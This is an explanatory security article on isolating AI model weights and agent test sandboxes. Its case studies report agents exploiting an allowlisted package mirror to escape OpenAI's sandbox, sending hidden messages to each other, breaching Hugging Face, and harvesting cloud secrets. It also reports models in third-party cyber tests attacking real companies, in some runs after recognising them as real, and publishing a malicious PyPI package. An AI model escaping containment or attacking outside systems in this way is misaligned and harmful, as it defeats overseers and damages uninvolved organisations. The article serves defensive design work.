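# Isolating AI evaluation systems and model weights from general-purpose software and networks

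## What isolation means and how a compromise spreads

In computer security, isolation means keeping a system apart from other systems so that an intruder, malicious code or a misbehaving program on one side cannot reach the other. Operators of power stations and factories have long relied on it. AI developers now apply it to the files that make up a trained model and to the machines on which they test what a model can do.

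The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside. Most isolation is looser. People use the term for anything from a locked room with no cables to an ordinary office network with a few restrictions, and in practice these setups differ in which connections remain and what they can carry.

### What developers isolate, and from whom

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A 2024 study on securing weights by RAND, an American research organisation, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the weights avoids nearly all of that cost. According to RAND, a thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. Running the model costs an estimated less than half a cent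 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Model weights are easier to protect because they fill terabytes, and copying that much data over a network produces a lot of traffic that someone may notice. An engineer, by contrast, can memorize the model's architecture. Commercial use makes the weights harder to isolate, because a model that serves customers all day can hardly operate without a network connection.

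An evaluation environment is the computers, networks and services on which developers or outside testers examine a model, before or after release. Many of these tests involve agents, which are models that run code and use tools to complete a task. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one arrangement, in which the testing program, Inspect, stays outside a sandbox (a confined environment) and sends the agent's commands into it, where they run. The model itself runs elsewhere. Confinement matters because the commands come directly from the agent being tested, and testers cannot easily predict which tools it will need, how skilled it will be or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it. Some of AISI's tests measure whether an agent can escape.

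AISI classifies this confinement along three axes. Tooling limits which tools the agent may use, host isolation stops it from taking over the computer that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems. No sandbox can be completely sealed, because the testers need to get results out. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines a sandbox as including monitoring, intervention and evidence capture, each of which needs a channel across the boundary. AISI already considers the possibility that a future agent might attack Inspect itself through such a channel.

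With model weights, the main worry is someone outside stealing them, so isolation should keep intruders out and the weights in. In an evaluation, the main worry is the agent being tested, which is already inside, so different advice is useful. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for operators of industrial equipment, recommends that every connection start from within the protected network, so that no port is open to incoming connections from outside. This suits a waterworks but doesn't help someone testing an agent, because the agent's traffic already starts inside the network.

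The two purposes overlap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed. The threats it lists include AI models that may "exfiltrate themselves" by copying their own weights out. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against foreign states to address much of this threat too, and their draft so far contains no measures specific to the model.

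Security engineers divide what they protect into three properties:

- Confidentiality: nobody reads or copies the data without permission.
- Integrity: nobody alters the data or the system without permission.
- Availability: the system works when its users need it.

Owners weigh confidentiality, integrity and availability differently. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from NIST, the American standards institute, gives the example of a power plant whose managers see no harm in a leak of sensor readings but grave harm in a false or missing reading. For model weights the priorities are nearly the reverse, and RAND's study covers only their theft, not their integrity or availability. In an agent evaluation, much of what is at stake belongs to other people, whose systems an escaped agent could damage. Isolation protects confidentiality and integrity better than availability,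 because disconnecting a system from the network blocks thieves and saboteurs but also the vendor's remote engineers and overnight updates.

### Degrees of isolation

The common degrees of isolation, from weakest to strongest, are firewall rules, network segmentation, destination allowlists, one-way gateways and the air gap. This order is rough because engineers build segments and allowlists largely out of firewall rules, and a neglected air gap may protect less than a well-maintained firewall.

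A firewall is a device or program that checks traffic against rules and allows or blocks it. Simple rules look at the sender's and receiver's addresses, the type of traffic and its direction. A stateful firewall also tracks open connections, so it lets in replies to requests it has allowed out. Malicious content can therefore enter through a permitted connection. A machine allowed to request a web page, for example, will receive whatever the web server sends back. Some firewalls also inspect content, but they must first decrypt any encrypted traffic, and an attacker who compromises the inspecting device can then read all the traffic it decrypts. Outbound rules need particular scrutiny. NIST finds that operators vary considerably in how they control traffic leaving an industrial control network, and suggests making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones.

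Network segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them. In the Purdue model, which many factories use, levels run from physical equipment at level 0 up to business systems at the top. NIST advises rules that stop a level 4 machine from communicating directly with anything at level 2 or below. Operators often add a buffer zone between office and plant, where an intermediary machine relays requests. An attacker can still cross by moving one zone at a time, and the boundaries don't restrict movement within a zone. The NCSC describes an undivided plant network on which a contractor connecting remotely to his designated equipment could also access every other device. Security engineers call this spread from machine to machine lateral movement.

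A destination allowlist blocks all outbound network traffic except traffic to named addresses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes such a list as a way to limit what an AI agent can reach, but warns that the protection is incomplete if one of the agent's components can use an unfiltered channel or a helper tool outside the sandbox. The list also controls only which destinations the confined machine can contact directly. If a permitted destination fetches files, forwards messages or stores data for others to read, the machine may be able to do the same through it. This is called an indirect path, a route to the outside through a shared service or neighbouring system. Lists also grow, and an engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), warns that the claim to have an air gap "erodes one quietly-added dependency at a time". A dependency is any other software that a program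 needs to run. The blog's author wants an automatic check that rejects any new version of the program that adds one.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that passes data in one direction only. Because the hardware fixes the direction, a configuration error can't open a return path. The NCSC warns that a diode "solely ensures data directionality", so a malicious file can still cross in the permitted direction. What the gateway protects depends on which way it points. If it only lets data out of a plant, head office can monitor the turbines but can't send commands to them. This protects the plant's integrity well, but the same arrangement would not stop model weights from leaving. A gateway that only lets data in stops secrets from leaving by that path, but it admits malware along with the data.

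Few systems can work with traffic in only one direction. The security manual of the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes that a diode requires separate paths for incoming and outgoing data. The NCSC advises against the shortcut of installing a diode in each direction and using software on the trusted side to process whatever arrives. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* does include diodes in a design for protecting weights, with limited connectivity as an accepted tradeoff.

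An air-gapped machine has no network connection, so data moves on and off it only on physical media such as USB drives and disks. It still needs software updates, which administrators have to download elsewhere and install by hand, and the trade publication TechTarget notes that patches fall behind if administrators grow lax. Files from the internet therefore still reach the machine, but later. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the known ways to steal weights, and separately lists intercepting the signals that equipment gives off as it works.

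A system can also still be called air-gapped after it has been connected to other networks. According to *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, joint guidance from several government agencies, industrial networks that operators traditionally kept separate now connect to business systems, outside vendors and cloud services. A single unsecured radio link that is missing from the network diagram can change where the network's boundary actually lies without anyone noticing.

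### Targeted and untargeted compromise

NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker singles out an organisation, may spend months preparing, and tailors the method to its systems and staff. In an untargeted attack, attackers "indiscriminately target as many devices, services or users as possible", using mass emails, booby-trapped websites or scans of large parts of the internet. Untargeted malware spreads to any vulnerable machine it can reach. NCSC advises every organisation with an internet connection to assume that it will be the victim of an untargeted attack.

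Targeted and untargeted attacks overlap. Once defenders discover a tool built for a single purpose, other attackers usually adopt it, sometimes within days. Attackers can also lose control of what they release. Computer Weekly's *Uncontrolled cyber attacks on UK cyber defenders' radar* reports that the NCSC considers preparing for such attacks just as important as preparing for targeted ones. An isolated system therefore can't rely on obscurity alone, which may protect it from a spy who has never heard of it but won't stop untargeted code that has a route to it.

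There are four such routes. The most obvious is a live network connection, such as an open port that a scanner finds, a link in an email, or a line that a vendor uses for remote support.

Removable media carry files, along with any malware hidden in them, between machines that share no network. The NCSC paper mentions attackers who give away infected USB sticks at a trade fair. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a device.

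Owners willingly let in software and updates, which makes this route hard to close. NIST observes that industrial operators, with few exceptions, depend on outside suppliers for products, upgrades and patches, and they inherit the suppliers' risks. AI developers face the same problem with training data. Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to hardware components because both can carry an attack from upstream, and they concede that the best available screening is insufficient against a sophisticated adversary.

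The last route is through employees and contractors, who have access because their work requires it. A few abuse it for money or out of a grievance, and others connect an infected laptop by mistake. RAND's 32 interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else, including how feasible some of the more exotic attacks are.

A contractor who brings a software update on a USB drive uses three of the four routes at once. An air gap closes only the network route, and it probably increases the use of the other three, because people now have to carry in by hand whatever used to come over the network. RAND lists 38 methods of attack on model weights in nine categories, and concludes that strong security against one category does not protect an organisation from the rest. An agent under test can use some of the same routes in the opposite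 direction. A live connection is the easiest, but the agent could conceivably also use a file that a tester carries off the machine.

### Why general-purpose software matters

Operating systems, browsers, office programs, code libraries and web servers are general-purpose software, made for many uses and run by a great many organisations. A flaw in a common program exists on millions of machines, so attackers have good reason to look for it, and a tool that exploits the flaw also works on an isolated copy of the program if it can reach that copy. The NCSC paper describes off-the-shelf tools that scan for publicly known flaws in operating systems and applications. Nearly 8,000 new flaws had entered the American national database in the twelve months before the paper's publication in January 2016. Malicious updates can also reach organisations that the attacker never targeted. If somebody slips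 bad code into a popular library to rob online shoppers, a laboratory that installs the library gets the code too.

Every additional program also adds code that may contain flaws. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in. It includes features that work as intended, such as macros, the small programs inside office documents. A server that only runs a model doesn't need a web browser, and installing one adds all of the browser's weaknesses.

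The obvious remedy is to install less. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only necessary software on machines with direct access to protected weights, and would run only code that had passed testing and been signed. NIST recommends a list of permitted programs for industrial machines, which it says works there because those machines change little. Such a list suits agent evaluations much less well, because the agent writes new code and requests new libraries as it works, and the test may be meant to measure its skill at doing so.

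Purpose-built software also has flaws. Fewer attackers study it than study common software, but it also has fewer people to fix it, while common software gets regular patches. Software on an air-gapped machine has its flaws from the day it is installed, but gets patches only when someone carries them across the gap.

### A test server and its package mirror

Suppose a laboratory wants to test how well an agent writes software. It runs the agent's commands on a test server with no internet connection. The task requires public software packages, which are code that programmers publish for anyone to use, so the laboratory lets the server contact one other machine, a package mirror. The mirror is an internal server that fetches public packages and stores copies for other machines. It is the only entry on the test server's allowlist, and it is allowed to connect to the internet to fetch packages.

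When the server requests a package, the mirror sends its stored copy or, if it has none, fetches the package from the public collection first. If someone uploads a malicious package to that collection, even without a particular target in mind, and the agent requests it, the mirror will deliver it to the server even though the server has no internet connection.

A compromise can also spread from the test server to the mirror. If the mirror's general-purpose server software has a flaw, an agent on the test server can exploit it to run commands on the mirror, which may have internet access. All the test server's traffic would still go to the one permitted address, so an inspector who examined only that server would correctly report that it had no internet connection. If forty other machines in the laboratory use the same mirror, the agent may be able to reach those too.

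So the server is only as isolated as the mirror. The laboratory could fill the mirror with reviewed packages beforehand and cut the mirror's own connection before the test begins. A bad package that slipped through the review could still do harm on the server, but neither it nor the agent would have a live route out through the mirror. However, any package the laboratory forgot would stay missing, and the agent may fail the test for that reason alone. tianpan.co allows either an empty list of destinations or a "tightly-controlled internal mirror". A laboratory that keeps its mirror online has to patch, monitor and restrict it as carefully as the firewall, because the mirror is now part of the boundary.

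## OpenAI's evaluation sandbox and its shared package server, 2026

OpenAI's arrangement for running its agents was much like that laboratory's but far larger, and in July 2026 it failed in much the same way. During a test of hacking skill, and without being told to, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's package mirror, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public use. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the network, the warnings staff received and the changes the company is making, in enough detail to examine the case as a failure of network design.

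The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a more restricted form. The other, which was responsible for most of the intrusion, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

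### A short list of permitted services

OpenAI ran each task in its own container, a software compartment that has its own files and tools but shares the host machine's operating system. An agent inside typically had a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI set each container's network access separately, depending on the task. It intended some containers to have no internet access or tools, and gave others limited browsing or packages.

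Containers got packages from Artifactory, JFrog's commercial package server, which OpenAI hosted on its own research network. For some workloads, OpenAI also added WebCache, which supplied internet content under centrally enforced rules. OpenAI says it used an internal package server so that agents could install what they needed with less direct contact with outside networks, and so that the work would run more reliably. Reliability matters in a test that launches tens of thousands of agents, since a slow or missing public website could spoil a run.

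When OpenAI first admitted its part in the incident, on 21 July, it called the sandbox a "highly isolated environment", as quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The sandbox could connect only to destinations on a very short allowlist, but one of them was a live, general-purpose server with its own internet access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells software-development tools, blames engineers' usual practice of considering what data could leave through each allowlist entry but forgetting to ask what the entry itself can reach.

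The events of 9 July support GitLab's argument. That day an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the firewall rules permitted traffic to Artifactory, and the agent reached the internet through it.

The server also connected the sandboxes to one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. An agent could therefore notice that agents in other sandboxes were fetching packages from the same place. OpenAI had also issued one credential to many workloads, which let agents leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI's network controls were meant partly to show which agent had done what, and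 a shared credential makes that harder.

The agents had plenty of reason to test these limits, because ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Some of them are probably impossible. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR also found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. The two organisations differ somewhat on the agents' aims. OpenAI describes agents searching for solutions online, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. In both accounts, agents that couldn't finish a task inside the sandbox had a use for outside information, and Artifactory was one of the few tools they could reach.

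### Three months of warnings

OpenAI later established that the earliest sign was a file an agent wrote to the package server on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't fetch because its container had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Within days, agents in other runs were using the server to ask one another for missing files.

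On 26 May agents got through Artifactory to the internet for the first time. Around then an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages on the server and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI mentions no action that followed. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache to reach Hugging Face, where they used credentials that users had accidentally made public to create files and a relay. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July break-in, but agents had misused both shared services by the end of May.

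Agents took administrator control of the package server on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted responders to suspicious scanning inside the research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. They made this diagnosis two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

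An outage finally interrupted it. The agents generated so much traffic that Artifactory went down late on 4 July, cutting off OpenAI's own researchers. Staff investigating on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other evidence that somebody had taken over the server as an administrator. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A security alert about the same server a week earlier had not prompted any such action.

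On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions that the agents had exploited and restricted the requests the agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached an outside website.

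The repair had closed the known holes without changing the design, so Artifactory was still a complicated program with a live internet connection. Agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to find new flaws found another one. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand why the messages mattered. Responders had linked the board to ExploitGym on 27 June, but that information hadn't reached the people who could have kept the tests switched off.

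Activity then grew quickly. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's systems were compromised from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

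OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. It concerned a different target, OpenAI's cloud systems. Agents in a later run had found access material that earlier agents left on the package server, and were moving into those systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

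Even on 19 July, responders did not begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours after the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. It also says the monitoring it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, since METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI was assessing its own monitor, and it already knew what to look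 for. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

Outside reviewers have confirmed only part of this history. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agent runs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July. METR gives the formal range as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records it read date from 7 July or later, so the difference matters little. The review covered what the agents did, but not the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's investigation. OpenAI is the only public source for the decision of 27 June.

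METR discloses that it took no payment for the analysis but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings.

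### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

The agents entered Hugging Face through the servers that process datasets uploaded by its users. They ran commands on 41 of those servers and took full control of at least one production machine. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of machines managed together) and a privileged foothold in another. They spread from a single server to several clusters in less than 13 hours, over a weekend.

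The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, its messaging system and its VPN, the private network through which staff connect from elsewhere. Hugging Face had restricted network access to its code, but agents used the VPN credential to enrol an outside machine, which the restrictions then treated as internal. Hugging Face had stored that credential in a production cluster, so an intruder who broke into the cluster could also get past the network restrictions around the code.

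Customers lost much less. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The only customer records they read concerned search queries. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and that a check of its published software packages found them clean. This is probably the most important limit on the damage, because other organisations download models and code from Hugging Face, and an altered file could have spread the compromise to people who had nothing to do with the test.

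Some of Hugging Face's internal controls worked. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a secondary account, reports that an allowlist blocked a connection to a managed database and that a rule about which programs may run blocked a malicious build script. OpenAI's investigators found that an agent modified a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed without reaching production. One GPT-5.6 agent that had taken over a server's identity could read information about that server, but the cluster's permissions blocked its broader requests.

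Accounts conflict on whether the agents got into Hugging Face's production database. ITPro reports that they did, but Intelliway reports a refused connection, which suggests they failed to get into at least one managed database. OpenAI's more detailed chronology describes agents obtaining limited results from a database behind the dataset servers and stealing credentials for production databases, but it doesn't describe them copying a main customer database. Most likely, the agents saw a small amount of database content and had credentials they could have used to request more.

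Goldman and Gold (2026) report in CNN's *The OpenAI lab leak was more extensive than we thought* that agents used leaked passwords to enter four accounts on outside services. They probably used one to disguise where their traffic came from and another to store stolen data, and only read what was in the other two. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a relay. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised.

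Schneier, a security expert, compares the incident with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988, because both were experiments that escaped from a laboratory. The comparison fits OpenAI's position better than Hugging Face's. OpenAI had chosen no victim, as with untargeted malware, and no human ordered the attack, but Hugging Face was still targeted. The worm infected any vulnerable machine it reached, whereas the agents picked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about their test, and then spent days adapting their methods to its systems.

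### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, denied all outbound network access to workloads in the research environment and cut off their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the internal research model and of models derived from it. It then began allowing work to restart case by case, under new restrictions.

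The longer-term changes correspond fairly closely to what went wrong:

| Weakness in July | Change that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|
| Isolated containers had a route to the internet through the package server | High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access, and at most a cached service for specific tasks |
| Agents got around the outbound controls | Two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster |
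| Containers shared an operating system with their host | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code |
| A shared service was easier to take over than the boundary around it | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces each service that these workloads can still reach |
| Agents created new openings from OpenAI's cloud to the internet | Technical controls stop workloads and services from changing their own network boundaries |
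| Responders took hours to begin stopping the runs | A company-wide tool to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, still in development in August |

The ban on indirect access is the change that addresses the cause. In July the outbound controls worked as configured, allowing traffic to Artifactory because OpenAI had put it on the list of permitted destinations. A second network layer helps if the first fails, but one with the same list would have allowed that traffic too. Virtual machines also improve what AISI calls host isolation. Each runs its own operating system, so an agent that takes control of one still has another barrier to cross before it controls the physical machine, but this does not stop the agent from using a permitted connection to reach a vulnerable server.

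High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service where a particular task needs it. If the service holds only pages fetched beforehand and can't fetch more, an agent that takes it over can reach only those pages. The risk is greater if the same service also fetches live pages for others, which OpenAI says it may do for other research workloads, case by case. A flaw in the service could then give a high-risk workload the internet connection that the rules forbid, unless OpenAI keeps the two uses on separate machines. OpenAI's report doesn't explain how it separates them.

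The new rules for responders address the mistake of 27 June more directly than any network control does. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour by a model. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the on-call staff left the run going because they saw no need to stop it, which would not have been enough under the new rule. OpenAI is also building a mechanism that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

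In August much of this was still planned. OpenAI used phrases such as "is being restricted" and "is developing" for several of the measures, and METR's terms excluded the planned fixes. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its findings and suggest improvements, but as OpenAI's own adviser. OpenAI also intends to have its models attack the research network regularly to test its boundaries. The models' skill at such attacks caused the original problem, and using it for testing is sensible provided that the testing agents are themselves well confined.

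### Would an offline copy have been enough?

OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages onto a disk in advance, carried the disk to the test machines and given the containers read-only access to it. This would have removed the route that the agents took in July. The agent that gained control of its virtual machine on 9 July had already tried to get out directly and been blocked. Without a live package server to reach, it would have had to find another weakness.

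If every sandbox has its own copy of the packages on a read-only disk, agents have no shared server to take over, or on which to leave messages for each other or a means of access for later runs. A shared offline server is a weaker solution because agents could still exploit its software and perhaps exchange messages through it. If it sat in the same cloud cluster as Artifactory, they might also use it to move into OpenAI's other systems, as they did on 19 July. Neither arrangement would keep out a malicious package already in the public collection.

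An offline copy would have closed the route that mattered in July, but the research environment would still not have been air-gapped. WebCache would still have served the workloads that needed it, and the containers would still have run on cloud infrastructure with its own management connections.

OpenAI doesn't estimate what this would cost, but some of the drawbacks are clear. Someone has to predict which packages the agents will request and keep the copies up to date by hand. If an agent fails only because a package is missing, OpenAI will underestimate how dangerous the model is. Missing material can also cause the behaviour that the copy is meant to contain. The agents of 8 and 12 May began probing the package server because they couldn't get files they needed. A laboratory that cuts the connection should expect more such attempts and should remove impossible tasks.

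These drawbacks look manageable for ExploitGym because it is a fixed set of tasks. An engineer could record which packages the agents request in ordinary runs and copy those to the disk. Training runs would be harder to supply this way because they cover many kinds of work and their needs change. OpenAI's system already allowed different network settings for different workloads, including no network access, so the company could probably have run its hacking tests with an offline copy of the packages and kept the package server for less risky work.

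OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". That is a fair defence for April, since even the strict tianpan.co blog accepts a tightly controlled mirror. The defence is weak for 7 July, when OpenAI's staff restarted the tests with a rebuilt package server that still had a route to the internet, even though they knew agents had taken over the server once.

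## Cyber evaluations that had internet access, 2026

OpenAI's agents had to take over a package server before they could reach Hugging Face. In two other sets of hacking tests that became public over the next few weeks, agents targeted real organisations without having to break out, because their machines already had internet access. Irregular, an Israeli company that AI developers hire to test their models, had left the connection open in an environment that Anthropic and OpenAI understood to be sealed. In the other set, AISI staff had deliberately turned the connection on.

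A simple check before a test begins can find an internet connection that should not exist, but testers who want a connection have to decide what it may carry and then monitor it.

### An invented company with a real address

Irregular typically runs thousands of simulated attacks before a developer releases a model, and usually has 48 to 72 hours to do it. *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents to one of Irregular's most sophisticated sets of tests, which measures whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack. In one scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee of a fictional medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of its simulated systems.

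Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time the check missed a little-known domain with the same name. The environment had internet access, so a model searching for the company by name could find a real website. In a handful of runs, models found and attacked it. The mistake would have been harmless on a closed network. The site lacked several common protections, and Irregular says most leading models could easily exploit it.

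It is less clear why the connection was open. Irregular writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available". In the same post, it argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, and it promises customers clearer documentation of each test's setup to prevent misunderstandings. Anthropic refers to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. Someone at Irregular may have enabled the connection for a good reason without the customers learning of it.

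Irregular says it missed the attacks partly because they were rare and usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of turns (steps in the agent's work). The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks, because attacking is the task, so ordinary monitoring software raises alarms constantly and people can't read them all. To pick out the few attacks on targets outside the test, a monitor would have had to distinguish those targets from the ones that belonged to it.

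This explains why nobody noticed what the models were doing, but it is a weaker excuse for not noticing the internet connection. Any traffic from a supposedly sealed network to an outside address is a fault, whatever it contains. A tester can check for this by trying to load a public web page from inside the network. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), calls ruling out internet access a matter of "basic control measures".

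Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it runs so many that this low rate offers limited reassurance. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one attack on a real target.

### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the damage. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching the records of past ones. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs.

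Four of the six runs involved the name clash. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the target was real but carried on. In a fifth run, an internal research model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the company wasn't part of the exercise.

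In the sixth run, Claude Mythos 5 compromised machines it had not sought out. As part of its plan against a fictional company, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install code. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

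Claude did not know the security company existed when it published the package. The package came from a test with a single fictional victim, but to the owners of those 15 systems it was untargeted malware. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install. A machine used to open suspicious packages evidently held useful credentials and could send them out.

Anthropic wrote to the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings three days later.

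In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explains that its first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident in those records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and the breach had gone undetected for more than six months even though Anthropic had the evidence. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious as these four.

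Anthropic has also revised its account of what the models believed. Their instructions said that they had no internet access and did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of the simulation, and that this was more an operational failure than a fault in the models. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards the convenient belief that the systems were simulated. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

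Testers can't rely on a model to stay within a boundary that the network doesn't enforce. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Which companies had the same problem

Three other developers have confirmed breaches during Irregular's tests. OpenAI's breach happened because of the name clash. According to OpenAI (2026), a model exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also connects Irregular with the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI says the two incidents are separate.

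Meta has given fewer details. It said in a statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Irregular linked this breach to the same evaluation.

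Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google confirmed the breaches in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* explains that only one breach came directly from the name clash, when Gemini guessed a password for the real company's service. In the other two cases, Gemini searched the web for the company's name, found public files containing other companies' credentials, and used those credentials. Google says that Gemini stopped each time. Google made sure that the three companies knew but, according to The Irish Times, saw no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage.

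Irregular says that all the incidents its customers had disclosed by August came from a single evaluation scenario. When Google's case became public, an Irregular spokesperson described it as the same problem again, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). But Anthropic says each of the three incidents it reported in July involved a different scenario.

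The open internet connection is most likely the common factor in all the cases. The name clash accounts for four of Anthropic's runs, OpenAI's case, one of Google's three and apparently Meta's, but not the malicious package, which needed only a route to PyPI. Irregular now wants to recheck its invented names before every run, since anyone can register a matching domain at any time. Rechecking is sensible, but it would not have stopped the package.

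### AISI's runs in July

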